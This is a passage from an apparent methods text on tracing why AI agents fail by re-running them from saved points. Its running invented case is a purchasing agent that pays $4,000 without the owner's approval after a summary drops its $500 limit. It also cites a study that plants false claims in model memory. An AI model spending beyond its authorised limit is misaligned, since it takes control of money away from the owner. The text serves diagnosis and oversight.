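Changing the source of a statement can matter as much as changing its content. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own written reasoning and then asked the model to check its work. In some versions they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in the system's memory. They tested nine models on three kinds of problem, in 12 combinations with 30 tasks each, and counted how often the model explicitly called the claim wrong.

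In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside source produced a statistically significant increase in the correction rate, and the largest increase in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The other two combinations already had high correction rates. On arithmetic, Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but flagged it in 86.7% of tasks when it also appeared as a memory.

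The experiment was not quite a change of source, because the original claim stayed in place and the researchers added a second copy. Repetition might have drawn the model's attention to the error. To check this, they tried repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning, which raised the rate by only 6.7 points, a difference that could easily be chance. They also varied how they presented the second copy to Qwen2.5-72B:

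| Second copy of the wrong claim | Explicitly corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| In square brackets | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| Between meaningless tags | 40.0% |
| As a system memory | 70.0% |

So setting the claim apart accounts for up to 23 points of the increase, and presenting it as a system memory accounts for another 30. Without such controls, an investigator who moved a remark from one source to another could easily mistake the effect of the new formatting for that of the new speaker.

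The result also depends on the outcome the researchers chose to measure. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, and changing the source had little effect on their final answers. The study is therefore not evidence that attributing a claim to someone else makes a model more accurate.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-72B would adopt a wrong claim. It did so about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning and at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. But adding one sentence that told the model to treat its memory as true, without checking, raised the rate for claims in memory from 3.3% to 70%. The effect of a source therefore depends on what else the agent has read about it. For the purchasing agent, "stop asking about every little thing" might have little effect in a supplier's email and a large effect in a notes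 file that the agent has instructions to trust.

### Changing the history but not the world

Any of these edits can go wrong if the event also changed something outside the history. Suppose the investigator repairs day 3 so that the history shows the agent asking about the $620 purchase and never making it. The money has still left the account, and the seller's receipt is still in the inbox. On day 6 the agent may notice the discrepancy and contact the owner about it. That would look like caution about the $4,000, but the cause would be a mismatch that the investigator created and that could not arise in a real run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call such a combination of history and surroundings "off-support".

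Even when the agent notices nothing, the edit measures only part of the event's effect. Let P(h, s) be the outcome probability, the share of re-runs that end in the outcome when the agent continues from history h with the world in state s. Let h′ and s′ be the history and the world as they would have been under the chosen alternative. Then:

direct effect of the history = P(h, s) − P(h′, s)

total effect = P(h, s) − P(h′, s′)

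The direct effect covers only what the agent was shown, with the world held as it actually turned out. To measure the total effect, the investigator has to rerun the agent from before the event or change the history and the world together. For the $620 payment, the second option could mean returning the money and removing the receipt as well as editing the messages.

Sometimes the investigator wants the direct effect. One question about day 3 was whether the agent later treated its unapproved payment as a precedent. To test this without creating a contradiction, the investigator could edit the history so that the agent asks, the owner approves, and the agent then pays the $620. The money is gone in both versions, so the edited history still matches the account balance, but it no longer contains an example of the agent spending without permission.

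The coding experiment by Jin and colleagues changed the agent's environment instead, by starting agents from either correct files or the files their own earlier attempts had left. The harm from inherited files grew with each bug in the chain. In chains of three bugs, GPT-5.5 fixed 61.2% of first bugs, 70.4% of second bugs and 75.9% of third bugs when it always started from correct files, but 62.5%, 40.5% and 28.2% when it inherited its own files. The later bugs were no harder in themselves, so the decline came from the inherited files.

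The condition that also kept the old conversation tests the conversation's direct effect when the files are damaged. Jin and colleagues did not combine the old conversation with correct files, and it is hard to see how they could have done so sensibly, because the agent would have remembered writing code that was no longer there.

The researchers' choice of alternative also affects what the figures mean. The "correct" files contained the developers' own fixes, which often did more than the bug report asked for. In one example, the developers changed five files, but the agent changed only the two that the report named. A later test failed because it relied on the other three, even though the agent had edited the right file for the later bug. When the researchers could trace a failure to a single shared file, the agent had edited too little about nine times as often as too much. They acknowledge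 that some later tests depend on requirements that nobody could have inferred from the earlier reports.

The experiment therefore shows how the agent would have done if the developers had handled the earlier bugs. This is useful to a company deciding whether to let an agent maintain its code. It is less useful for judging how much harm the agent's mistakes did, because some of the missing edits could not reasonably be called mistakes. A fairer way to judge that harm would be to start from attempts in which the same agent had fixed the earlier bugs.

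### Letting the model write the alternative

Instead of writing an edit by hand, the investigator can return the model to the point just before a decision and let it decide again. This is called *resampling*. Every alternative it produces could have happened, because the same model produced it from the same text. Resampling also fits the minimal-rewrite rule almost automatically, and it measures contingency directly, since a decision that comes out the same way in 99 of 100 attempts was hardly contingent.

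*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies this method to the sentences in a model's written reasoning. The researchers removed a sentence, let the model write a new one and continue to an answer, and compared the new answers with those that followed the original sentence. In two fairly small reasoning models, sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty influenced the answer more than calculations or recalled facts did. These models were reasoning through problems rather than acting in the world, so the result may not carry over to agents, but it suggests that an agent's plans are a good place to start resampling.

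Sometimes an agent restates an idea after it has been removed. *Thought Branches* (2025) introduces a measure of this called resilience, which involves resampling repeatedly when similar content reappears. Suppose the purchasing agent wrote "small payments don't need approval" in its plan on day 3. The investigator resamples the plan and the new version lacks that sentence, but the agent writes much the same thing on day 5. Removing the day 3 sentence would then have little effect on the payment, even if the idea was essential to it.

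An investigator can ask what would have happened if the agent had not written that sentence on day 3, or if it had never had the idea. Only the second question requires the investigator to keep intervening, removing the idea each time it returns. The more often they intervene, the less the re-run resembles anything that would have happened without interference. If the idea keeps coming back, that suggests its source lies earlier in the run, perhaps in the owner's remark.

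Resampling also works only on what the model wrote, so it can't produce alternatives to the owner's remark or the supplier's demand. Someone has to write those by hand, preferably in the style of the sender's other messages, so that the agent doesn't react to odd wording.

The other limitation is that resampled alternatives tend to differ from the original in several ways. If the investigator resamples the agent's plan and keeps only the versions in which the agent promises to ask for approval, those versions may also be longer or more cautious about suppliers. If the agent then refuses to pay the $4,000, any of these differences could be responsible. Replacing Chamberlain with Churchill raises the same problem. One solution is to use resampling to find out what could have happened, then copy a single feature of the alternative into the original text by hand.

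### Three versions of "without the compaction"

In the invented case, at least three changes could test the owner's claim that the compaction on day 4 caused the payment.

1. **The compaction never happens.** The agent continues from the full text of days 1 to 4. This asks whether compacting the text made a difference at all.
2. **The summary keeps the limit.** The investigator adds one sentence about the $500 limit to the original summary and changes nothing else. This asks whether losing the limit made a difference.
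3. **The model writes the summary again.** The investigator restores the text from just before the compaction and has the model summarize it many times, without editing the results. This asks whether the loss of the limit was an accident or what usually happens.

The first version is the most literal reading of "without the compaction", but its results are the hardest to interpret. It restores the limit, but it also restores the owner's remark about not asking, the $620 payment and the thanks, all in their original words. It also makes the history much longer. The full text may not fit in the model's context window, and the investigator would then have to use a model with a larger one, changing both the history and the model.

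The second version is closest to a surgical intervention. For a fair comparison, the control should contain a harmless sentence of the same length in the same place. The second version's summary may be unlikely if this model rarely keeps spending limits, but it can still be used to test whether the missing limit caused the payment. Deciding whether the compaction was a turning point also requires knowing how often new summaries keep the limit, which the third version measures. If nearly all of them drop it, the loss was not contingent, and the owner would do better to examine how the product writes summaries than what happened on day 4.

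The timing of the second change also matters. If the investigator adds the limit on day 4 and lets the run continue, the agent has two days to act on it, and the result includes everything it does differently in that time. If the investigator adds the limit just before the supplier's demand on day 6, the result shows only whether a last-minute reminder would have been enough.

The first two versions could easily give opposite results. Suppose the agent asks before paying when the summary keeps the limit, but pays without asking when it has the full text, because the owner's remark and thanks outweigh the limit. The owner would then be right that a better summary would have prevented the payment, and the seller would also be right that the agent would have paid even without the compaction.

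## Re-running the agent from an earlier point

In the invented case, the investigator can test any version of "without the compaction" by returning the purchasing agent to day 4 and letting it work through to day 6 again. The investigator restores the agent and everything around it, then runs it both unchanged and with the edited summary. Each kind of run must be repeated many times because the model may decide differently each time.

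Re-running an agent from an earlier point requires restoring its history, its environment (the files, inbox and accounts it can reach), and the programs that were running, including whatever they held in memory. If any of these is wrong, the re-run starts from a situation the agent was never in.

### Continuing without a change

The investigator also needs to re-run the agent with nothing changed, because a single run in which it paid doesn't show how often it would pay. Suppose the investigator puts the $500 limit back into the summary, and the agent asks for approval in 70 of 100 re-runs. That is strong evidence for the owner's explanation only if the agent asks much less often with the original summary. If it also asks in 65 of 100 re-runs with the original summary, restoring the limit made little if any difference.

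In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether language models could diagnose failures by agents doing office work for a simulated online shop, and measured how often an agent recovers without help. The diagnosing model read a failed run, then chose one step and one replacement action. The researchers restored the shop to the moment before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They repeated this with the agent's original action and subtracted that success rate from the rate with the replacement. All 62 failures came from tasks the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. Yet when the researchers restarted at a random step and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time.

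In one case, a model proposed a different refund amount at step 42. The agent failed in all five continuations with that amount but succeeded in three of five with its original amount, so the correction may have made things worse. Without the runs using the original amount, the correction would have seemed useless but harmless.

Recovery rates vary a lot between settings, so an investigator can't rely on a rate from someone else's experiment. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 web tasks that teams of agents had failed and found that starting over, up to three times, rescued at most 6.9% of them.

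Comparing the re-runs with a fresh start also helps. *Before the Fall* does this for small models that use simulated calendars, orders, email and inventories. Of 25 failed runs, it attributes 5 to the agent's inability to do the task and 13 to something that happened during the run. The other 7 gave unstable results. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent test would give a new copy the $500 limit and the supplier's demand on its first day. If the new copy pays without asking, the previous week may have had little to do with the payment.

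### Snapshots and re-execution

One way to get back to day 4 is to restore a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the agent's surroundings. This is quick. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that saving a whole virtual machine takes 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds and restoring it takes 120 to 700 milliseconds. However, this only works if someone saved a snapshot at the time.

Snapshots can also be incomplete. Some coding agents return to an earlier point by resetting their files with Git, which tracks versions of files. This loses any running process, such as a half-finished debugging session. The parts of a snapshot also have to come from the same moment, since files saved at noon and accounts saved at 12:05 may form a combination that never existed. *Planarian* avoids this by saving local files and remote services together as one version.

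Restoring an earlier state can fail silently. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied old database files back into AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the software kept using the databases it already had in memory and gave no error message. They noticed only because they compared the restored data with the original.

The other way to rebuild a past state is *re-execution*, which means repeating the recorded actions from the beginning. It needs only a good log and a copy of the starting point, but it goes wrong if an action has a different result the second time. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used it on coding agents. They repeated each recorded command in a fresh copy of the original environment and compared the output and the changed files with the record after every step. They ignored harmless differences, such as timestamps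 and temporary file names, and discarded the run if anything else differed. They rebuilt 70 of 94 runs. The remaining 24 had printed other values that change from one execution to the next.

Discarding those runs was sensible, but an investigator with only one run to explain can't discard it. The check also covers only the commands' output and their changes to files, so it could miss a difference in the memory of a program that was still running.

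Luan and colleagues rebuilt only the agents' side of the run. They restarted the agents from the original task and intercepted every call to a model or tool, returning the recorded result if the call matched the record exactly and stopping the replay otherwise. This prevents the agents from taking a different path before the chosen point, but it doesn't repeat their effects on the outside world. If an agent added an item to a shopping basket in the original run, it will receive the same confirmation in the replay, but the basket will stay empty unless someone restores it separately.

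The same failure recurred in 80.8% of these replays, compared with 68.0% of complete reruns. With replay, 52.4% of the failures recurred in all three attempts, compared with 41.4% without it. Holding the early part of the run fixed therefore made the original failure recur more often, but about a fifth of replays still ended differently. Complete reruns rarely succeeded, so most of those that didn't repeat the original failure must have failed in some other way, which is another reason to define the outcome narrowly before starting.

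Repeating the same commands doesn't guarantee reaching the same state, either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make this criticism of a study by Min and colleagues, who compared how agents continued with and without a new summary at 590 compactions. Min and colleagues checked that both versions had re-run the same list of commands, but not that the commands had produced the same state. The states may well have matched, since AppWorld behaved consistently in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's small tests.

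Re-running the purchasing agent with the real bank would pay the suppliers a second time. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's computer wouldn't bring the money back, and the agent might pay the $4,000 again when it continues from there. Banks and other services often have checks to block duplicate requests, but according to *ACRFence* (2026), agents tend to word their requests differently after a restore, so the checks may not recognise them as duplicates. The investigator therefore needs a stand-in for the bank before re-running the agent.

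### When identical snapshots produced different runs

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether identical snapshots lead to identical runs. They used a simulated environment in which tool calls failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script chose every action and retried any failed call, with no language model involved, so any difference between runs had to come from how they restored the environment.

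The researchers saved 24 states and restored five copies of each. The copies matched the saved state on every measure they had, and all five started with the same seed. (A program's random numbers usually come from a fixed sequence, which the seed determines.) The table shows in how many of the 24 states two continuations differed.

| Comparison | Tools fail 5% of the time | Tools fail 20% of the time |
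|---|---|---|
| Restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 | 20 |
| State rebuilt by re-execution with the live run | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy with the saved random-number position, with the live run | 0 | 0 |
| Final grade, in any comparison | 0 | 0 |

The mismatch arose because the snapshot didn't record how much of the random-number sequence the live run had already used. Every restored copy therefore started the sequence again from the beginning. This made the copies agree with one another, but their tools failed at different moments from those in the live run. The differences were about as common as would be expected from unrelated sequences, roughly 45% of states at the lower failure rate and 84% at the higher one.

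Saving the random number generator's position, and restoring it along with everything else, eliminated every difference. Re-execution never had this problem because repeating the earlier steps used up the same random numbers.

Comparing restored copies only with one another would have missed this fault. The shared seed made it harder to notice. In an earlier version of the experiment without a shared seed, the copies disagreed with one another in 17 states at the lower failure rate and 22 at the higher, which would at least have made an investigator suspicious. The final grade would not have revealed the fault either, because the script kept retrying until it succeeded and so got the same grade however often the tools failed.

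This was a small test of one environment, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences change what a model does. The differences could easily matter more with a model, because a script tries again after a failed call, while a model might give up on a supplier's website and send an email instead.

### Exact and statistical replay

How closely a re-run must match the original depends on the claim it is meant to support. In *exact* replay, a re-run with nothing changed repeats the original step by step. In *statistical* replay, individual re-runs may differ, but each outcome occurs as often as it would if the original situation were repeated many times.

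Statistical replay is enough to identify a turning point, because a turning point is an interaction that changes the probability of an outcome. For example, statistical replay can support the claim that keeping the limit in the summary lowers the chance of an unapproved payment from 80% to 20%. Exact replay is needed for a claim about one particular course of events, such as that this agent would not have made this payment if the summary had included the limit and every other chance event had gone the same way.

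Re-runs that share a random seed can make a statistical claim unreliable. If 100 re-runs all get the same sequence of tool failures, they sample the model's choices 100 times but the environment's randomness only once. Giving each re-run its own seed avoids this.

A related technique, used in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026), is to reuse the same seeds for every version being compared. The same tool failures then occur in the edited and unedited runs, so less of the difference between them is due to luck. This is hard to apply to the model's own choices because, as Shah notes, there is no simple way to give two runs the same randomness once their text differs.

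Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish a *replay certificate*, a measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when nobody has edited anything. For a claim about one course of events, the certificate would give the rate of exact matches. For a claim about probabilities, it would show that a named measure, such as the success rate, differs by less than a margin the researchers chose in advance.

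The purchasing agent has only one original run, and a single payment doesn't give the investigator a payment rate to compare with. A reasonable substitute is to reach day 4 both by restoring a snapshot and by re-executing the log, then continue the run many times from each. If the agent pays about equally often in both sets of runs, the snapshot probably isn't missing anything important. This comparison wouldn't reveal an error that both methods share, such as an unrealistic stand-in for the supplier.

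### Why hosted models don't repeat themselves

Most agents use a model that runs on its provider's computers. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it always choose the most likely token, but its output often still isn't repeatable. Some of the newest models don't let users set the temperature.

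The reason is that computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Providers process requests from many customers together, and Shah explains that the size of the group can change how the computer does the calculation. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens comes first. The model then continues from a different token, and the two answers may have little in common by the end.

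Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model with the same seed, at a temperature of 1, and none of the four answers they could compare matched the originals. On a system they controlled, all 34 matched. Four comparisons are very few, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed, but Shah also reports that a local model handling one request at a time repeated its output exactly.

Providers also change their models. An investigator who finishes the unchanged re-runs in March and starts on the edited ones in April may be comparing two versions of the model. Alternating between edited and unedited re-runs reduces this risk, because an update then affects both groups. Canale and Soulis point out that models with downloadable weights avoid the problem, since anyone can keep a fixed copy.

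If the purchasing agent runs on a hosted model, the investigator probably can't replay a run exactly. They can still estimate how often the agent pays, but can't say what it would have done on a particular occasion.

### What existing systems test

Several research systems re-run agents from partway through a failed run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed some of them and found that none reported a measured replay certificate. The systems differ in how much they execute.

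Shah's Causal Agent Replay offers the widest choice of changes. It can rerun a decision, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that point on. For the purchasing agent, this could mean redoing the plan from day 3, making the agent send the owner a question, rewording the supplier's demand, restoring the limit to the summary, or using a different model from day 6. The system runs each version repeatedly, reports the uncertainty in its results, and has methods for identifying one step as the turning point or dividing credit among several.

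Shah tested the method on artificial examples with a known answer, such as a three-step run in which only the middle decision mattered, and it found the right step. The test is worthwhile because a method that fails on three steps is unlikely to work on three thousand, but passing it is weak evidence that the method works on long runs. The system is designed to report how often replayed actions match the recorded ones, but Shah doesn't give a figure.

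*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies real failures by teams of agents. Its system divides a run into attempts, starting a new one whenever the agents make a new plan. A language model suggests what went wrong in each attempt and rewrites a plan or an instruction. The system then restores a saved checkpoint, inserts the new text and reruns the agents from there three times. On two sets of web research tasks, 17.6% of these reruns succeeded. The rate was 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on maths problems.

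The researchers counted a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of the three continuations succeeded. This test doesn't account for how often the agents would have succeeded from the same checkpoint with the original text. Two other methods, which let the agents criticise and revise their final answers, rescued none of the 26 failures in one of the harder sets. That suggests luck wasn't the whole explanation, but those methods started from the end of the run, so they can't replace an unchanged re-run from the same checkpoint.

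Ma and colleagues separate wrong diagnoses from failed tests. In one case, the system's diagnosis was that an agent had failed to find a file, so it told the agent to open the file. The agent had already opened it once, and it still failed after opening it again, so the diagnosis was wrong. In another case, the system told an agent to go straight to the bottom of a web page. The agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen, so the test didn't show whether the diagnosis was right. Between 29% and 67% of the diagnoses on the web tasks were inconclusive, mostly because agents couldn't carry out the new instruction. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, the system solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

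The system in *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) picks a suspicious step, inserts a correction, re-runs the agent and uses the new outcome to help identify the faulty step. It located errors more accurately than other methods using the same diagnosing model on all four benchmarks tested. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the experiments included harmless messages and corrections at the wrong step as controls, which is more than many studies do. But the paper doesn't explain how the system restores the earlier state or measure how well it does so.

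*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces one step at a time, trying three alternatives for each, and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. This method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). But the system re-executes the rest of the run only when it has a program that can do so, as in the programming tasks. For web searches, a language model predicts what would have happened. The researchers checked 30 of these repairs by hand on each of two web benchmarks and judged about 91% and 86% of them correct.

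The web results have a more serious weakness. The model that wrote the corrections could see the right answer, although it was told not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 points on a set of hard web questions. The rate in the main experiment was only 21.9%, so most of those repairs may have depended on seeing the answer. Removing the answer made almost no difference on maths problems and slightly improved the results on programming tasks.

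Even a real, well-controlled repair doesn't always identify the cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 would fix the refund, but so would correcting the amount at step 40. Likewise, forcing the purchasing agent to ask on day 6 would prevent the payment regardless of what had led to it.

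### The cost of re-running

The shortlist for the purchasing agent has five candidates. Re-running the agent 100 times from each produces 500 continuations, and unchanged controls would add as many as 500 more.

Many of these re-runs would take days. Reaching the demand on day 6 takes four days from the remark on day 2, three from either the payment or the thanks, and two from the compaction. If we count re-runs from day 6 as taking no time, one re-run from each of the five points takes 12 days in total, so 100 from each would take 1,200 days of agent time, not counting controls. Running 100 copies at once would shorten the wait to 12 days but wouldn't reduce the bill.

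One remedy is to end each re-run as soon as the agent either pays or asks the owner, without waiting to see whether the supplier delivers. This loses little here, because the outcome being studied is the payment. Stopping on day 5 and asking the agent what it would do about a large bill would take much less compute, but what an agent says about a hypothetical bill may differ from what it does with a real one.

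Simulated suppliers, customers and banks save even more time, since the agent probably spent much of the original week waiting for replies. In Canale and Soulis's shop, every tool gives the same result in the same situation, so the researchers can check that each restored run matches the record exactly. But simulations are less realistic, and a simulated supplier may accept a polite request for more time when the real one would have cancelled the order. The simulation also needs its own clock, or an agent restored to day 4 may notice that the date is wrong.

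Using a smaller model would also take less computing. Canale and Soulis mostly studied small models because they estimated that re-running a leading one would take 10 to 100 times as much. But this works only for studying agents in general, because replacing the purchasing agent's model would mean testing a different agent.

Staged sampling reduces the number of re-runs by concentrating them where the success rate seems to have changed. Shen and colleagues began with 8 continuations from every fifth step up to step 50 and from every tenth step after that. If the success rate differed by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring sampled steps, they tested the step halfway between them and kept halving the gap until they had narrowed the change to a single step. They did this for up to three gaps per run and raised the number of continuations to 32 on each side of the largest drop.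 With some further checks, this came to 331 continuations per failed run. An average run had 61 steps, so testing every step 32 times would have taken about 1,950 continuations.

This shortcut has two weaknesses. A decline of a few points at a time never triggers the closer search, so the method is much better at finding turning points than gradual drift. Also, 8 continuations give only a rough estimate, so the largest apparent drop is often partly due to chance. When the researchers tested such drops further, many shrank, leaving a smaller drop they had not retested as the largest. Only 13 of the 47 runs ended up with 32 continuations on each side of the drop the researchers treated as decisive.

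For the purchasing agent, it would make sense to start with perhaps ten re-runs from each candidate, edited and unedited, then use the rest of the budget on the candidates that seem to matter. The final estimate should use only new re-runs, because the first ten helped decide which candidates to pursue.

### Signs that a re-run can't be trusted

- The unchanged re-runs almost never end in the outcome. The original payment may have been a rare accident, but the restored state may also be missing something. Restarting just before the payment can help to tell these apart. If the agent still hardly ever pays, the investigator should check the exact text in its context before drawing any conclusion.
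- The agent notices something odd, such as a missing email or a balance that doesn't match its notes, or asks whether this is a test. It may then be reacting to the fault and not to the edit.
- The agent doesn't act on the edit. If the investigator inserts an instruction that the agent can't carry out, the result says little about whether the original instruction mattered.
- Chance events are identical in every re-run. If the same website fails to load at the same moment each time, the copies probably share a seed.
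- Many re-runs crash or end without a score. If the edited version makes the agent work longer, it may hit a time limit more often, and leaving out the unfinished runs would then bias the comparison. Shen and colleagues handled technical failures by repeating any continuation in which the system had killed a process or couldn't complete the scoring.
- The unchanged re-runs give different results at the beginning and end of the experiment. The provider may have updated the model, or one re-run may have left behind files that affected the next.

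## Measuring how much each interaction mattered

If the investigator re-runs the purchasing agent many times from day 4, the share of re-runs that end in an unapproved payment shows how likely the payment was by then. Repeating this from several points in the week shows when the payment became likely and which interactions made it likely. Historians worked out what this measurement should capture long before anyone could make it.

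### Adequate and chance causes

In *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, Weber calls a group of conditions an *adequate* cause of an outcome if they would have led to it in most of the circumstances that might have accompanied them. If the outcome also needed some unusual circumstance, he calls the connection *chance* causation. He borrowed the idea from the physiologist Johannes von Kries, whose work lawyers were already using to decide when a person's act had caused a harm.

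Weber explains the difference with dice. How someone shakes the cup helps determine the number they throw, but no rule connects a style of shaking with throwing a six, so the shake is only a chance cause of the six. Moving the die's centre of gravity favours one side however people throw it.

Meyer claimed that any accident would have set off the Berlin fighting in 1848. If he was right, the two shots resembled the shake of the cup, and the political situation was the adequate cause of the revolution. Weber would attribute the revolution to the shots if someone could show that Berlin would probably have stayed calm without them, though he found that hard to imagine.

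Weber uses the same idea to correct a claim about the Battle of Marathon, where the Greeks defeated a Persian army in 490 BC. Meyer argued that the battle decided between two futures, the free and worldly Greek culture that followed and a religious culture under Persian protection. Weber thinks historians can defend the claim that a religious culture would have been the adequate effect of a Persian victory, but not that it *must* have followed. They can support the defensible claim with evidence that Greece already had oracles and mystery cults, and that Persia used national religions to maintain control elsewhere.

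Whether a cause counts as adequate also depends on which conditions the historian groups together. In the invented case, the owner's instructions and thanks on the first three days may not be an adequate cause of the $4,000 payment, but the same instructions together with a summary that left out the limit may be.

Weber thought historians could compare such chances only roughly. Putting a number on a chance requires many repetitions in which certain conditions stay exactly the same while everything else varies unpredictably. This is possible with a die, which stays the same while the throw varies, but nobody can rerun Greece in 490 BC. Rerunning an agent from a saved point comes close to meeting the requirement, because its history and files stay fixed while the model's random choices differ each time.

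The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem also treats contingency as a matter of degree. For her, an outcome is contingent to the extent that it is sensitive to initial conditions and later interference, and necessary to the extent that many different beginnings would have led to it. An investigator can test both kinds of sensitivity by changing the starting point of the re-runs and by interrupting them, perhaps with an unrelated request from the owner on day 5. If the agent pays just as often despite the interruptions, the payment had become hard to avoid.

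### The outcome probability after each interaction

Let p(t) be the outcome probability just after interaction t. The jump at t is the change since the interaction before it:

jump at t = p(t) − p(t−1)

In the invented case, suppose the investigator restores the agent just after each of the five events and lets it continue 100 times without edits. The outcome is again an unapproved payment of more than $500.

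| Re-runs start just after | Outcome probability | Jump (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the $500 limit | 4% | – | – |
| B: "stop asking about every little thing" | 10% | 6 | ±7 |
| C: the $620 payment and the thanks | 22% | 12 | ±10 |
| D: the compaction | 71% | 49 | ±12 |
| E: the supplier's demand | 90% | 19 | ±11 |
| The $4,000 payment | 100% | 10 | ±6 |

A has no jump because the investigator has no re-runs from before A. The last row is certain by definition, since the payment is the outcome.

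The margins allow for luck in the re-runs. For n re-runs from each point, the usual approximation is:

margin = 1.96 × √[ p(t)(1 − p(t))/n + p(t−1)(1 − p(t−1))/n ]

Ranges calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of experiments. The range for the owner's remark runs from −1 to 13 points, so these re-runs don't show that it had any effect. The range for the $620 payment and the thanks runs from 2 to 22 points, which is good evidence of some effect but leaves its size very uncertain. For the compaction, even the bottom of the range is 37 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many re-runs. With 400 re-runs from each point and the same percentages, the jump for the remark would be 6 ± 3.5 points, which would be enough to show that it mattered a little.

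Neighbouring jumps also share an estimate. If the 22% after C is too high by chance, the jump at C looks too big and the jump at D too small. Extra re-runs from just after C would improve the estimates of both jumps.

The investigator chose this run because it ended in a payment, so the probability had to rise from 4% to 100% and the jumps had to add up to 96 points. The table's new information is that about half of that rise happened at a single interaction.

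The 49-point jump means only that payments were much more common in re-runs from just after the compaction than in re-runs from just before it. It doesn't measure the compaction's share of the blame or of the causing, because every condition had to be in place for this payment to happen. Weber criticised John Stuart Mill and the lawyer Karl Binding for similarly treating an outcome as the result of a contest between causes that favoured it and causes that resisted it.

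The supplier's figure depends on how the investigator built the stand-in. The outcome can't occur without a demand, and it occurs in 90% of re-runs from just after the demand but only 71% of those from just after the compaction. The stand-in must therefore have sent the demand in about 79% of the re-runs from day 4. If the investigator had instead scripted the demand to arrive every time, the probability after the compaction would have been 90%, and the supplier's jump would have been zero. The compaction's jump would have grown from 49 points to about 62. Either version is acceptable, but the investigator should report which one produced the numbers.

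### Contingent and important

García-Montoya and Mahoney offer a way to measure both parts of their definition of a critical event, contingency and causal importance. Contingency is the share of possible cases in which the event doesn't happen. Causal importance depends on how close the event comes to being necessary for the outcome and how close it comes to being sufficient. They set two thresholds:

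- The event must score well above 50% on either necessity or sufficiency.
- It must score well above 0% on both.

Historians have to imagine the possible cases. For an agent, re-runs can supply many of them.

In the invented case, the investigator reads the summaries in the 100 re-runs from just after C and finds that the compaction dropped the $500 limit in 22 of them. (22% of these re-runs also ended in the payment, but that is a coincidence.) The other 78 summaries kept the limit, so its loss was contingent. The investigator then keeps the supplier's demand in place and compares the two kinds of summary. The agent pays without asking in 90% of re-runs where the summary omits the limit and in 10% where the summary includes it. Losing the limit was therefore about 90% sufficient for the unapproved payment. It was also about 90% necessary, in the sense that 90% of re-runs that kept the limit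 had no unapproved payment. Both figures are well above their thresholds.

These figures are also connected to the jump. Before an interaction happens, the outcome probability is an average over the ways it could go. If c is the chance that it goes differently, and q is the outcome probability when it does, then:

p(t−1) = (1 − c) × p(t) + c × q

p(t) − p(t−1) = c × (p(t) − q)

So the jump is the event's contingency multiplied by the difference it made. For the compaction, c is 0.78, p(t) is 71%, and q is about 8% (the 10% above times the 79% chance of a demand). The difference is 63 points, so the jump is 0.78 × 63, or about 49 points.

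This explains how an important event can have a small jump. The outcome could not have happened without the supplier's demand, so the demand made a difference of 90 points. But the stand-in failed to send it only about 21% of the time, so the jump was 0.21 × 90, or about 19 points. The person who blames the supplier is right that the demand was necessary, but a demand of some kind was likely to come anyway.

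García-Montoya and Mahoney say that an important cause of a contingent outcome must itself be contingent. The supplier's demand looks like an exception, because it was expected but led to an unexpected payment. The demand was necessary for the payment and also somewhat sufficient, since the agent pays in about 28% of re-runs that contain a demand if the limit's survival is left to chance. Together, these are arguably enough to meet their thresholds for importance.

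Similarly, if the stand-in for the owner says something like the owner's remark in most re-runs from day 1, the remark's jump will be small even if it strongly affects the agent. The investigator should therefore compare re-runs with and without the remark before dismissing it.

The results of real compactions may depend less on chance than the result in the example. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) counted how many of three categories of prohibited behaviour coding agents left out of their summaries. From the first compaction onward, GPT models left out more than one category on average, so a category was missing more than a third of the time on average.

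In the inbox experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, summaries dropped the user's instruction 75% of the time. If the purchasing agent's summaries dropped the limit that often, c would fall from 0.78 to 0.25 and the jump would shrink from 49 points to about 16, even though losing the limit would be just as harmful.

### Large jumps and early jumps

Two large jumps may differ in how long before the outcome they came. Two political scientists, Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, combine size and timing in one score. They define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. The *probability jump* measures how much more likely the outcome became and how close to certain it was afterwards. The *temporal leverage* compares how long the effects lasted with how long the juncture itself took:

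criticalness = (P_after − P_before) ÷ (1 − ln P_after) × ln(T_after ÷ T_juncture)

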